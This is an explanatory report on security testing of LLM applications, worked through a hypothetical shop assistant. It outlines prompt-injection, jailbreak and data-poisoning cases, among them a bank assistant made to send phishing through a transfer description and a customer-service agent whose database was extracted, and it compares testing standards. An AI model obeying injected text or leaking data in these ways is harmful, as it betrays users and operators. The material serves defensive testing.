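# Security testing of applications built on large language models

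## What is being tested, and against whom

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes text and computes a likely continuation, one fragment at a time. An LLM application combines such a model with instructions, data sources, tools and a user interface. Common examples are customer-service chatbots, coding assistants and programs that summarise a mailbox. Security testers attack these applications, with the owner's permission, to find out what an outsider could make them do. Part of the work is ordinary security testing, since the web server under a chatbot can have the same faults as any other web server. The rest deals with the model, because much of the text that reaches it comes from people the owner has no reason to trust.

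Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, argue that the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, account for only part of the risk. A sentence that is harmless in an isolated chatbot can do a lot of harm in an assistant with permission to change a database. They therefore define the system to include the prompts, search components, memory, tool interfaces, monitoring and human operators.

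### The parts of an application

A hypothetical online shop has a support assistant on its website. The assistant searches the shop's help pages and order records, issues refunds through a tool, and shows its answers in a web page. A customer logs in, writes that her kettle arrived broken, and asks for a refund.

The application first assembles a prompt, the text that the model will continue. The developer's instructions, or system prompt, go at the top and describe the assistant's job and the refund policy. The customer's message follows as user input. In a step called retrieval, the application also searches the help pages and the order database and adds whatever looks relevant. The model then generates either an answer or a tool call, a short structured request to refund a given order by a given amount. Ordinary software recognises the tool call and carries it out. The application adds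 the result to the prompt and runs the model again, repeating this until the model produces an answer for the web page to display.

The assistant is an agent because it chooses and carries out actions through a tool. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes agents as this same loop, in which software prompts a model, processes the output, and returns the results to the model in the next prompt.

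A trust boundary is a point where data or requests pass from a less trusted party to a more trusted one. The chat box is the obvious one here. The help pages are another, because the shop lets customers post tips beneath the official text, and the search index holds both. Gift orders create a third, because the sender's message appears in order records that otherwise look like the shop's own data. Vissers and Van hamme (2026), in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, describe the same problem at a bank, where the assistant's prompt included the description field of a transfer, which anybody who sent money could fill in. Real support agents often receive untrusted text through more channels than the shop's does. Intigriti's *Hacking AI customer service agents*, which covers a 2026 conference talk, lists email and knowledge bases among the routes of attack.

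There are also boundaries between the assistant and the systems it can reach. The order search must return only the logged-in customer's records. The refund tool has authority that strangers lack, but it receives requests from a model that has just read their text. Beede's *Confused Deputies in Slack* describes a month-long exercise which found that two workplace assistants were acting through service accounts with more permissions than the employee who was asking. The customer's browser is also a boundary because it may treat part of an answer as code.

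Two more boundaries date from before the assistant went live. The shop downloaded its model from a public repository, then trained it further on old support conversations, half of which customers had written.

### One stream of text

The model receives the system prompt, the customer's message, the help page and the gift message as a single sequence of tokens, the word fragments that it processes. SQL injection exploits a similar problem in databases. An attacker types a fragment of the database language SQL into a form field, and poorly written software pastes it into a query, which the database executes. Developers prevent this with parameterised queries. They send the command with a blank in it and supply the customer's input separately as a value, so the database never interprets the input as a command.

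*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why prompts have no equivalent to a database's separation of commands from values. A language model only predicts the next token from all the text so far. David C, who wrote the post, prefers to compare prompt injection to an older problem, the confused deputy, in which someone tricks a component with more authority than they have into using that authority for them. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he thinks language models are inherently confusable and that designers should limit what a confused one can do.

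Developers use special markers to label each passage of a prompt as system instructions, user message, tool result or the model's own reasoning, and they train the model to give each label a different authority. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested how well the labels work. They wrapped identical web text in each label in turn and trained a classifier to recognise the label from the model's internal activations. They then applied the classifier to a conversation about gardening. Passages in the style of the model's own reasoning scored 85% as reasoning with the correct labels, 83% with no labels, and 85% when the researchers labelled the whole conversation as a user's message.

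That is one conversation in one model, but the attack results support the same conclusion. When the researchers forged reasoning to justify a forbidden request, the attack succeeded 61% of the time, but only 10% of the time after they rewrote the reasoning to keep the argument and remove the style. An outsider controls style and may also be able to imitate the labels themselves, because tool output enters the same token stream as the genuine markers, as Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) point out in *Same Bytes, Different Authority*.

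Researchers can measure how well a model separates instructions from data. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) supplied a formal definition of this separation and a dataset for estimating it. *ASIDE* (2025), an attempt to build the separation into the model's architecture, used that dataset's 9,160 pairs of instructions and inputs. The tester puts an unrelated instruction in the instruction part of a prompt, then in the data part, and compares the outputs. A model scores well if it follows the instruction in the instruction part and ignores it in the data part.

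Whether any model could score perfectly against an attacker is disputed. In the preprint *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) argue that none can while trusted and untrusted text share one internal representation. Suppose an ideal observer sees one such representation, equally likely to come from either source, and must guess which. The lowest achievable error rate is P = ½(1 − TV), where TV is the total variation distance between the two sources' distributions. TV is 0 if the distributions coincide and 1 if they do not overlap at all, so any overlap leaves some error.

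For single tokens the overlap is certain, because "refund" gets the same vector whoever typed it. Pant and colleagues assume, but do not prove, that the overlap continues deeper in the network, where context has altered the vectors. This makes the argument weaker where it matters most. The argument also rules out only a guarantee, and does not show how often attacks would succeed. The exceptions they list are more useful in practice. The theorem does not cover a system in which something outside the model authorises the action, such as refund software that checks the order's price and delivery status itself.

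Even a perfect separation of instructions from data would leave a security gap. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) notes that false data can corrupt a tool's arguments even when the model follows no planted instruction. For example, if a tip posted under a help page misstates the refund limit, the model may copy the wrong figure into a refund request.

### Prompt injection, jailbreaks and who gets hurt

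Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of the developer's or user's. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the text into the application. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker places it in content that the model reads, such as an email, a web page or a gift message sent through an online shop. A jailbreak is a prompt that a user writes to make a model produce what its developer meant it to refuse.

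People confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, and Willison (2024) complained of hearing speakers use the first term for the second. The categories overlap. Natanzi and Tang allow that a jailbreak can be a kind of prompt injection or the goal of one, and NIST classes jailbreaks as direct attacks while noting that an indirect injection can use the same techniques. For a tester, the useful distinction is who attacks and who is harmed. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) write that in a jailbreak the user works against the model's designer, usually to obtain content that is harmful in general, whereas in a prompt injection a third party works against the user's intent and harms particular people.

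At the shop, a customer might use a jailbreak to get instructions for making something dangerous, harming the public and the shop's reputation. According to Fast Company's *No, McDonald's AI bot didn't go rogue*, researchers got Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, to list places to acquire dangerous chemicals. With a direct injection, a customer could get a refund the shop does not owe her or see another customer's address. An indirect injection works through an innocent user. When the gift's recipient asks where her parcel is, the assistant reads the sender's message and leaks her data through its reply. NIST observes that the primary user is in many cases the victim of such attacks. Monitoring that user for suspicious behaviour would therefore reveal little.

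### Weakness, vulnerability and exploit

A report of an attack may establish a weakness, an exploitable vulnerability or a demonstrated exploit. A weakness is a property that makes an attack conceivable, such as a model's tendency to follow instructions in the data it processes. It becomes an exploitable vulnerability when an attacker can reach it and gain something by exploiting it. A demonstrated exploit is an attack that someone has carried out against a particular version of a system.

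The bank case has all of these. The model could mistake data for instructions, and outsiders could reach it through the transfer description. Vissers and Van hamme, whose security firm Blue41 did the testing, sent €0.02 with an injection in the description. When the account holder asked a routine question about recent transactions, the assistant delivered a personalised phishing message. Blue41 has a product to sell, but its write-up names the bank and describes the steps.

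The findings in SecurityInfoWatch's *Retailer's AI Shopping Assistant Found Vulnerable to Five-Stage Exploit Chain* (2026) are harder for outsiders to check because they come from the security company Rein and the retailer is unnamed. Other claims are unsupported. Posts in 2026 appeared to show the McDonald's support bot debugging computer code, but Fast Company's source said an internal investigation found no evidence of this. Chipotle said the image in a similar post about its own bot was doctored and the bot did not use generative AI.

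A fix can also block an exploit without removing the underlying weakness. *Pwn the Enterprise* summarises how researchers hijacked a customer-service agent made with Microsoft's Copilot Studio and extracted the whole customer database connected to it. They list the flaw as fixed and explain that the injection they used no longer works. Only another test can show whether a differently worded injection would work.

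### What the attacker can see and touch

Any test result holds for an attacker with a certain kind of access, and Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels. An attacker with access only to generated text sends prompts and reads replies, as the shop's customers do. An attacker who also sees output probabilities, the scores the model gives to each possible next token, can tell when a change of wording has brought the model closer to compliance, even if the visible reply is still a refusal. An attacker with the full weights can inspect the model's internal states and compute which changes to a prompt would most raise the chance of the output he wants.

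The shop's customers may have more access than they appear to. The shop's model came from a public repository, so anyone who identifies it can download the same file, develop an attack on it and try that attack on the website. NIST reports that attack strings found on open models can also work on closed ones, though the shop's extra training may stop some of them from working. Withholding the weights protects the shop less than one might expect, because Nasr and colleagues found attacks that compute directly on the weights still unreliable and generally recommend methods that work on the text itself.

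Attackers differ in what they can change as well as in what they can see. NIST calls the power to alter documents that a model will read "resource control", and an attacker at the shop can use it by posting a tip or writing a gift message. To control training data, a customer could write odd support conversations and wait for the shop to train on them. An attacker who can change the model's parameters might upload a doctored file to the repository. Natanzi and Tang add insiders, who can reach logs, prompts and settings. The two expect real attackers to combine these powers, for instance by starting as an ordinary user, planting a page and waiting for the application to retrieve it.

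### What each test asks

The tests differ in which boundary they examine. Applied to the shop's assistant, they come down to these questions.

| Kind of test | Boundary | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Training-data sanitisation | Old conversations to model | Do card numbers, addresses or planted records survive the cleaning? |
| Screening of prompts and retrieved text | Messages, tips and order records to prompt | Can a planted instruction pass the screen in a form that the model still follows? |
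| Model verification: origin and integrity | Repository to shop | Is this the file that the supplier released? |
| Model verification: hidden behaviour | Repository and training data to shop | Does a particular trigger switch on behaviour that the shop never wanted? |
| Output validation | Model to web page and refund tool | Can model output run code in a browser or pay a refund that the policy forbids? |
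| Adversarial testing of the whole application | All of them together | Starting from an ordinary account, can an attacker get money or another customer's records? |

*AI security testing*, a guide from the software-security body OWASP's AI Exchange, advises testing some boundaries without the model. A tester can query the document index with different customers' credentials and see whose records come back. If the index returns another customer's order, the test has failed even if the model then leaves it out of its answer, because the data has already crossed the boundary. Testers can also send forged refund requests straight to the tool. A rule that exists only in the system prompt will not stop these requests. For attacks on the application as a whole, the guide recommends keeping every production filter in place, since an attack on the model alone is weak evidence of how the system that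 customers use would respond.

It also distinguishes technical success from unacceptable harm. If a shop's assistant quotes a price, the only harm may be embarrassment to the shop, unless the quote is binding.

Data sanitisation and output validation are controls, meaning measures intended to prevent, detect or limit an attack. Data sanitisation removes or neutralises sensitive or malicious content before a model trains on it or reads it. Output validation checks what the model produces before another component displays, executes or forwards it. Having these controls in place does not show that they work. The OWASP guide tells testers to confirm first that a control works under normal conditions, because otherwise they cannot tell whether a control that fails under attack ever worked.

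After that, testing a control means trying to make it fail. If the shop strips card numbers from its old conversations, the tester plants numbers that are oddly spaced or spelled out in words and counts how many survive. If a filter blocks a well-known injection phrase, sending that phrase shows only that the filter is switched on. David C warns against relying on lists of blocked phrases, since an attacker can rephrase endlessly. A serious test therefore has to rephrase its attacks too, adapting them to the particular filter.

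## What the published checklists and test standards ask for

Several organisations publish procedures, risk lists and standards for testing LLM applications. These documents cover many of the same threats but differ in the evidence they ask for. Some accept a written design, while others ask for an attack success rate, the share of attacks that reach their goal.

### The general procedure, from scope to retest

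OWASP AI Exchange divides an assessment into eight steps. The first four, which come before any attack is sent, are to set the objectives and scope, understand the system, identify threats, and develop attack scenarios. The other four are to run the tests, assess the risks, make repairs in order of priority, and retest.

To set the scope for testing its support assistant, the online shop decides how much testing is enough and which outcomes it cannot accept, such as a refund that its policy forbids or a customer's address in a stranger's chat. The Exchange advises setting the minimum amount of testing in advance by stating which layers the testers will attack, how deeply, and with how many attacks. For an agent, the layers are the model's reasoning, the tools, the infrastructure beneath them, and any messages between agents. The shop has only one agent, so it can leave out messages between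 agents.

The testers then list every route by which outsiders' text reaches the prompt, including the customer tips and gift messages, and work out who could use each one. A gift sender can write one short message and never sees the assistant's reply, whereas a logged-in customer sees every reply and can try again. Each scenario combines a route, an attacker and a goal. In the gift-message scenario, the attack succeeds if the recipient's address reaches a server that the sender controls.

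Testers can run the attacks by hand or automatically. The Exchange recommends testing single messages and long conversations separately, because a restriction that holds on the first turn may fail by the tenth. It also recommends reporting how often an attack succeeds, such as "the injection worked in 4 of 50 attempts", rather than only that it worked, because a model can respond differently to the same text.

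The Exchange ranks findings about agents by how far the agent acts on its own, whether the effect lasts into later sessions, whether it can spread to other agents, and whether anyone can reverse it. The shop might therefore deal with an address leak that occurs in 1 attempt in 50 before a wrongful refund that occurs in 1 in 10, because it may be able to recover the refund but cannot recall a leaked address.

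The shop then chooses its repairs and estimates the risk that will remain. For example, it could keep gift messages out of the prompt, since the assistant does not need them to locate a parcel. Finally, the testers repeat their attacks on the repaired system. They should include the attacks that failed the first time, because a change to a prompt or filter can weaken a defence that used to work.

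If the testers ran out of time before reaching the old support conversations, the Exchange would have them list that gap as a finding. Otherwise a reader might assume the conversations were safe.

Besides ordinary security testing of the software, the Exchange calls for performance validation, which runs the model on a fixed set of normal questions and compares its answers with the intended ones. A lasting change in the results can reveal that someone has poisoned the training data or altered the model.

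### Five documents compared

This procedure does not settle which threats matter most or how much resistance is enough. Five other documents address parts of that problem. OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026) ranks ten risks. Its AI Testing Guide is a collection of named tests, and its *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)* lists requirements for developers and auditors. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), also known as EN 304 223, is a European Standard. The World Digital Technology Academy (WDTA)'s *Large Language Model Security Testing Method* (2024) describes how to score a model numerically.

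| Document | Contents | Evidence that satisfies it |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP Top 10, 2026 | Ten ranked risks | None in particular, since the list serves to raise awareness |
| OWASP AI Testing Guide | 32 named tests in four groups | Results of the tests |
| OWASP AISVS 1.0 | 191 requirements in 12 chapters, at three levels | Verification of each requirement at the chosen level |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | 13 principles, each with detailed provisions | Documents, working controls and a security assessment that includes testing |
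| WDTA AI-STR-02 | Four levels of attack and two rates | A score out of 100 from at least 1,000 test prompts |

### How OWASP ranked the risks

OWASP released the 2026 Top 10 in August. The order below and the 2025 positions come from Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a summary by a security vendor. The last column applies each risk to the hypothetical shop.

| 2026 | Risk | 2025 | At the shop |
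|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | 1 | A gift message makes the assistant leak the recipient's data |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | The assistant shows one customer another's address |
| 3 | Excessive agency | 6 | The refund tool can pay any amount to anyone |
| 4 | Supply chain | 3 | The downloaded model is not the one its supplier released |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | 4 | Planted support conversations change how the retrained model behaves |
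| 6 | Unbounded consumption | 10 | Costly requests run up the shop's computing bill |
| 7 | Misinformation | 9 | The assistant invents a deadline for returns |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | 7 | A customer extracts the system prompt and tool descriptions |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | The search index returns records that the customer may not see |
| 10 | Improper output handling | 5 | The web page runs code contained in an answer |

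Earlier editions relied entirely on practitioners' judgement. For 2026, according to ReversingLabs, a security company that interviewed the list's founder, Steve Wilson, the project also gathered 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. Of these, 6,639, or about 86%, had enough detail for the project's classifiers to sort. The practitioners' vote counted for three-quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one-quarter. The project leaders wanted the incident data to be able to change a risk's rank when it differed widely from the vote, but they did not want one noisy year of data to overturn the vote.

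The most useful disagreements between the vote and the incident data were about prompt injection and misinformation. Prompt injection came first in the vote but would have missed the top ten on incident numbers alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP's explanation is that security teams work hard to stop injection, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database.

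That may be right, but a low count could have other causes. Victims may not notice an injection or may not report it, and a classifier may record it as the data leak it caused. Wilson also told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their injections faster than models are getting better at detecting them. If so, better defences probably don't fully explain the low count.

Practitioners ranked misinformation near the bottom of their concerns, but it ranked near the top in the incident data. Invicti describes this as the widest gap on the list. Misinformation rose only two places. A model can invent a returns deadline without an attacker, so a test made up only of attacks could miss the problem.

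The 75:25 weighting probably does not apply to rank positions. Prompt injection ranked first in the vote and eleventh or lower in the incidents, so its weighted rank would be at least 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5. Invicti writes that the vote and the data fully agreed on sensitive information disclosure, which finished second. If both ranked it second, its weighted rank would be 2, and it would have finished ahead of prompt injection. OWASP may have combined scores instead, so that a large lead in the vote could offset a low score in the data.

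The ranking averages over many applications, so a particular team may need a different order. Improper output handling fell to tenth even though OWASP widened it to include command-line terminals and programs that fetch links automatically. Advait Patel, a security engineer whom ReversingLabs interviewed, attributes the fall to other risks on the list being more urgent and does not think output handling has become safe. A team that displays model output in a web page should test that page early.

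OWASP's main advice for 2026, like David C's, is to limit what a fooled model can do. For testers, this means finding out what a fooled model can reach as well as how easily they can fool it.

### Named tests and verifiable requirements

Secondary sources disagree about how many tests the AI Testing Guide contains. *OWASP AI Testing*, a skills.cat page, gives a total of 44 test cases, but a December 2025 copy of the project's repository contains 32 test files, which OWASP sorts into 14 for the application, 7 for the model, 6 for infrastructure and 5 for data. The skills.cat page also numbers the application, model and infrastructure tests up to 14, 7 and 6, so a total of 44 would require 17 data tests.

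Several of the tests would apply to the shop, including those for indirect prompt injection, supply-chain tampering and poisoning during fine-tuning (the further training the shop gave its downloaded model). Others cover bias, toxic output, explainability or users' over-reliance on AI. A claim to have completed 20 of the 32 tests is therefore little evidence of security unless it lists which ones.

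AISVS is broader and more detailed, with 12 chapters on topics that include training data, input validation, access control, supply chain, agents and monitoring. OWASP wants every requirement to be verifiable, testable and implementable. A companion wiki describes the attacks each requirement addresses, the steps an auditor can take, and the known gaps in the available tools. The standard leaves governance to other documents, such as NIST's AI Risk Management Framework.

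An organisation chooses one of three levels according to its risk. Level 1 is a baseline for every AI application, including internal tools. Level 2 is for production systems that serve customers or process personal data, so the shop belongs there. Level 3 is for critical infrastructure, regulated industries and other likely targets of sophisticated attackers. Higher levels add more demanding controls, but an auditor can still report each requirement as met or unmet without measuring how often attacks succeed.

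### What ETSI makes mandatory

ETSI, a European standards organisation, adopted EN 304 223 in December 2025. National bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it and withdraw any conflicting standards. The standard's 13 principles cover an AI system's design, development, deployment, maintenance and disposal.

Each provision applies to particular parties. A developer creates or adapts a model or system, and a system operator deploys it. The shop is both, because it trained a downloaded model further and put it on its own website, so it cannot leave the developer's duties to whoever uploaded the original file.

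In ETSI's provisions, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. Developers shall ensure that everything they release has been tested as part of a security assessment, and operators shall test before deployment. Anyone who intends to use a released model shall also evaluate it again, so the shop cannot rely only on its supplier's results. But ETSI only recommends repeating security testing after a major update and using independent testers, so the shop could conform while its own staff did all the testing.

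The testing provisions in ETSI's EN 304 223 do not specify how many attacks to run or what success rate is acceptable. ETSI refers readers to a companion specification, TS 104 216, for guidance on assessing a system against the standard. ETSI also acknowledges in the standard that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems after the controls are in place.

### A score for resistance

WDTA takes the opposite approach and makes measurement the whole exercise. Its method covers attacks on a finished model and leaves poisoned training data and planted backdoors aside. It sorts the attacks into four levels by what the attacker knows:

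- L1, random: the tester asks ordinary questions in many different ways, using software to generate the variations.
- L2, blind-box: the tester uses known techniques, such as role play or a request nested inside a story, without adapting them to the model.
- L3, black-box: the tester reads the model's replies and improves the attacks, or brings over attacks that worked on an open model.
- L4, white-box: the tester computes attacks from the model's weights.

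The attack success rate is R = A/N, where N is the number of responses and A is the number that contain risky content. The decline rate is D = T/N, where T is the number of refusals. To get an overall figure, the tester multiplies the success rate at each level by a weight and adds the results:

R = P₁R₁ + P₂R₂ + P₃R₃ + P₄R₄

The final score is S = (1 − R) × 100. WDTA calls a score from 60 to 80 "qualified", from 80 to 90 "good" and above 90 "outstanding".

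The result depends heavily on the weights. For an open model like the shop's, WDTA suggests 40% each for L1 and L2 and 10% each for L3 and L4. Suppose such a model resists every L1 and L2 attack but fails against every L3 and L4 attack. The overall attack success rate is 0.1 + 0.1 = 20%, so the model scores 80, on the border between "qualified" and "good", even though a determined attacker would succeed every time. The case is extreme, but it shows why a tester should report the four rates separately.

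WDTA calculates both rates from test prompts alone and leaves out the false positive rate, which would measure how often the model mistakes ordinary questions for attacks. A model that refused everything, including ordinary questions, would therefore have an attack success rate of zero and a perfect score.

The method does include a rule for sample size, which many test reports could use. If a tester expects a success rate R and can tolerate an error of E in either direction, the number of prompts needed is

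M = z²R(1 − R)/E²

where z depends on the confidence level and is 1.96 for the usual 95%. For an expected rate of 10% and an error of two percentage points, this gives about 864 prompts. WDTA's own table lists 643, which corresponds to a z of about 1.69 and a confidence level of roughly 91%. Its test procedure also permits as few as 100 prompts at L3. With a true success rate of 10%, the margin of error at that size is nearly six percentage points, so the method is least precise about attacks that adapt to the model.

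WDTA's examples of a successful attack are mostly kinds of harmful content, such as discrimination, advice on phishing and disclosure of personal data. Testers can define other risks, and the shop would need to add unauthorised refunds. It would also have to check the payment records for these refunds, because the assistant's reply to the customer might not mention them.

### Three grades of evidence

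Evidence for a requirement can be of three grades: the control exists, it has passed one test, or someone has measured how well it resists attack. AISVS requirement v1.0-C9.4.3 and ETSI provision 5.1.2-2 illustrate how much these grades differ.

The AISVS requirement reads: "Verify that agent identity credentials rotate on a defined schedule." A credential is a secret key that the assistant presents to other software, such as the refund service, to prove its identity. Rotation means replacing the key regularly so that a stolen copy stops working. The ETSI provision requires developers and operators to design and implement AI systems "to withstand adversarial AI attacks, unexpected inputs and AI system failure".

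| Evidence | Credential rotation (AISVS) | Withstanding attack (ETSI) |
|---|---|---|
| The control exists | The settings replace the assistant's key every 30 days | The refund software checks each request against the order's price and delivery status |
| It passed one test | After a replacement, a tester presents the old key and the refund service rejects it | A tester plants an instruction in one customer tip, the assistant retrieves the tip, and no improper refund follows |
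| Its resistance was measured | Over many replacements, testers try old keys on every service that accepted them and report how often and how long they still work | Testers make many attempts at each scenario, revise their attacks to suit the shop's defences, and report the success rate for each |

For credential rotation, checking the settings and running a single test nearly satisfies the requirement as written. Ordinary software enforces key expiry, so a service that rejects an expired key today will probably reject one tomorrow. Measurement is still useful because a forgotten service may still accept expired keys. It also shows how much protection rotation provides. If keys last 30 days and theft is equally likely at any point, a thief can use a stolen key for 15 days on average. Rotation does not protect against prompt injection, because the assistant makes the harmful request with its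 own valid key.

The same two grades leave much more doubt about whether the shop meets the ETSI provision. A design document shows that the shop thought about attacks, and one failed injection shows that one wording failed once. If that injection works in one attempt out of ten, a single attempt has a 90% chance of missing it. To show that the system can "withstand" attacks, the shop has to measure how often they succeed. The provision sets no figures, so the shop and its assessor have to agree on how many attempts to make, how capable the attacker should be and what success rate they can accept.

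An assessment should state the grade of evidence beside each requirement, because "Meets 5.1.2-2" could describe a company that has only a design document or one that has spent weeks attacking its own refund tool.

### What checklists do well

Checklists help testers cover risks they might otherwise miss. A tester who focuses on prompt injection may never check what happens to the shop's old model when a new one replaces it. ETSI requires operators to securely delete a retired model and its data, which matters here because the old model was trained on customers' conversations. Unbounded consumption is also easy to overlook, because an attacker can run up a large bill without stealing anything.

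Published standards make assessments repeatable. OWASP gives every requirement in its Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS) a number that includes the version of the standard, and it locks each version after release. An auditor who checks v1.0-C9.4.3 next year will work from the same text as this year's auditor, so the company being audited can compare their results. The company can also name particular requirements in supplier contracts.

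A checklist is most useful as an easy way to find missing controls. Without running attacks or calculating statistics, an auditor can see from the settings that the assistant's key has never changed, that the refund tool has no limit outside the system prompt, or that nobody logs the assistant's actions. These findings are also more certain than a pass, because a control that exists may still not work.

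Larry Maccherone, a software executive whom ReversingLabs interviewed, doubts that inspection can make agents secure. He argues that an agent produces its behaviour afresh each time it runs, so nobody can approve it in advance, and that developers should concentrate on detecting failures quickly and adapting to them. But much of what surrounds the agent is fixed, and Dave Hayes of FusionAuth, an identity-software company, points out in the same article that permissions can be deterministic even when the model is not. For example, an auditor can check the largest refund that the payment system will allow, even though she cannot predict every refund the assistant will request.

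## Cleaning training data of secrets, personal details and planted records

Some of the old support conversations in the shop's training data contain information the assistant should never repeat. In one, a customer named Priya complains about a late parcel. She signs with her email address, types her card number with "double three" for two of the digits, and asks the driver to leave the box with the only dentist in her village. Underneath, a staff member has pasted the password for the courier's website. Other conversations may come from someone who hoped the shop would train on them.

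### What each cleaning step misses

Pattern matching searches for text with a fixed form. An email address contains an @ sign and most card numbers have 16 digits, so a pattern finds Priya's email address. It misses her card number because two of its digits are written as words. Passwords are harder to find because they have no fixed form, so a pattern can only match clues such as the word "password" nearby.

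Some scanners reduce false alarms by trying out each suspected secret. *Research finds 12,000 'Live' API Keys and Passwords in DeepSeek's Training Data* (Leon, 2025) describes a scan of the December 2024 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for training. The scanner, made by Leon's company, counted a key or password only if it could log in with it. It found 11,908 of them, spread over 2.76 million pages. Strings that resembled secrets but failed this check were far more common, and some may still be dangerous, because a password can belong to an internal system that the scanner cannot reach. If the shop finds a working password, it should change the password as well as delete it from the data, so that any copy the cleaner missed becomes useless.

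Finding names requires entity recognition, in which a trained model labels the words that refer to people or places. In *Mind the Gap*, Zafar and Nowaczyk (2026) tested Presidio, an open-source tool from Microsoft that combines patterns with entity recognition. They also tested Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, by asking it to list the personal details in each text. They generated 100 tidy messages and 560 messy ones, with problems such as typos, abbreviations and missing punctuation. The table gives recall, the share of identifiers that each tool found.

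| Identifier | Presidio, tidy | Presidio, messy | Qwen, tidy | Qwen, messy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US social security number | 100% | 100% | 100% | 92.2% |
| Card number | 90% | 70% | 100% | 54.3% |
| Email address | 100% | 95.2% | 100% | 93.8% |
| Phone number | 80% | 76.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Person's name | 96.7% | 95.1% | 73.3% | 77.7% |
| Location | 72.5% | 45.7% | 93.8% | 47.1% |

Qwen's result for card numbers looks worse than it would be in practice. The model labelled nearly half of them as social security numbers, which counts as a miss here, but a cleaner that deletes everything with a label would still remove them. The scoring is too generous to partial matches because it gives full credit for any overlap with the right type of identifier, so a tool that removed half of an address would count as having found it.

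On *REDACT* (2026), a harder, multilingual benchmark, Presidio found only 2% of partial mentions of personal information and 7% of obfuscated ones, such as Priya's card number. It found 7% of the most sensitive items, while GPT-4.1 found 74% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 77%. The phrase about the dentist poses a different problem because it identifies him without naming him. An entity recogniser could label the village and still leave enough detail to find him.

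Deduplication removes repeated text, though even perfect deduplication leaves one copy. It helps with privacy because models are more likely to memorise text that is repeated often in their training data. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) cites earlier measurements in which the amount of text that researchers could extract rose with both repetition and model size. In Leon's scan, 63% of the working secrets appeared on more than one page, and one key appeared 57,029 times across 1,871 subdomains. A tool that compares whole documents would keep many of these copies if the pages around them differed. The shop should therefore compare passages as well as whole conversations, since a customer's signature may appear at the bottom of forty different emails.

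Source checks establish where a record came from and who could have changed it. The shop might discard conversations from accounts that never bought anything, but this would not stop an attacker who was willing to buy a kettle. On the web, a reputable page can carry a stranger's comment. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, simulated such comments and followed them through the steps that turn a web crawl into training data. They found comment sections on 3.4% of 181,857 pages. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of those then passed the filters for format, language and quality. The chance that a comment planted this way reaches the training data is therefore

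0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13%

Deduplicating whole documents made no difference. At this rate, an attacker would have to target about 190,000 pages to get 250 planted documents into the final data, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated posting. They assume the attacker can post in every comment section, so the real number of pages may be higher.

After finding an identifier, the cleaner can replace it with a placeholder or an invented identifier. *SurrogateShield* (2026) argues for invented identifiers because they keep the text more useful. Invented names also make a missed real name less conspicuous, since a reader cannot tell which names are real. But they complicate testing. *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (2026) turned one tool's invented names back into placeholders because the language model that checked the output would otherwise have reported every invented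 name as a leak.

Cleaners also remove text that they should keep. *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026) examined transcripts that the data provider had redacted with Presidio, and found that the provider had missed 159 names and also redacted harmless text. The shop could likewise lose order numbers and refund amounts, and its assistant would then learn from conversations that no longer make sense. *Redacting Personal Data* (2026) therefore measures both the share of personal details that the cleaner finds and the share of business terms that it leaves in place.

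### How many identifiers remain

Suppose the shop has 10 million records and 200,000 of them (2%) contain one identifier each. A cleaner that finds 98% of the identifiers removes 196,000 and leaves 4,000.

Recall of 98% is possible on familiar text. OpenAI reports that figure on a public benchmark for Privacy Filter, a redaction model that anyone can download. The model did much worse in one specialised domain until it had extra training, which OpenAI reports raised its F1 score (a combination of recall and the share of redactions that are correct) from 54% to 96%. If the shop's cleaner had only the 78% overall recall that Presidio had on Zafar and Nowaczyk's messy messages, 44,000 identifiers would remain.

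More records leak if each contains several identifiers. If each of the 200,000 records has five, a cleaner with 98% recall finds all five in about 90% of records (0.98⁵), assuming that its misses are independent. About 19,000 records would still contain at least one identifier. For this reason, *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*, a paper on tools for removing names from criminal cases, counts failures by case. Presidio missed at least one name in 71.3% of cases, and a tool using GPT-5.4 did so in 22.8%. These figures come from the developers of a competing tool. Presidio may still have found most names, because a tool that finds 88% of names would miss at least one in a ten-name case 72% of the time.

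Testers can check a cleaner by marking the identifiers in a sample of the original records and measuring its recall, the share of them that it removes. They learn less by reading some of its output. If a cleaner leaves identifiers in 4,000 of 10 million records, someone who reads 1,000 cleaned records has a 67% chance of finding none. By the sample-size formula in WDTA's test method, measuring a recall of about 98% to within one percentage point takes about 750 identifiers. If only 2% of records contain one, testers would have to read nearly 38,000 records to find that many. Planting invented identifiers takes less work, but it measures recall only for the forms that the testers thought of.

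### Testing the trained model for leaks

After training, testers check whether the model can reproduce sensitive data that the cleaning missed. Natanzi and Tang point out that a privacy test must specify where the data is. If the shop's assistant reveals an address, it may have memorised the address in training or retrieved it from an order record. A test for memorisation should therefore run the model without retrieval.

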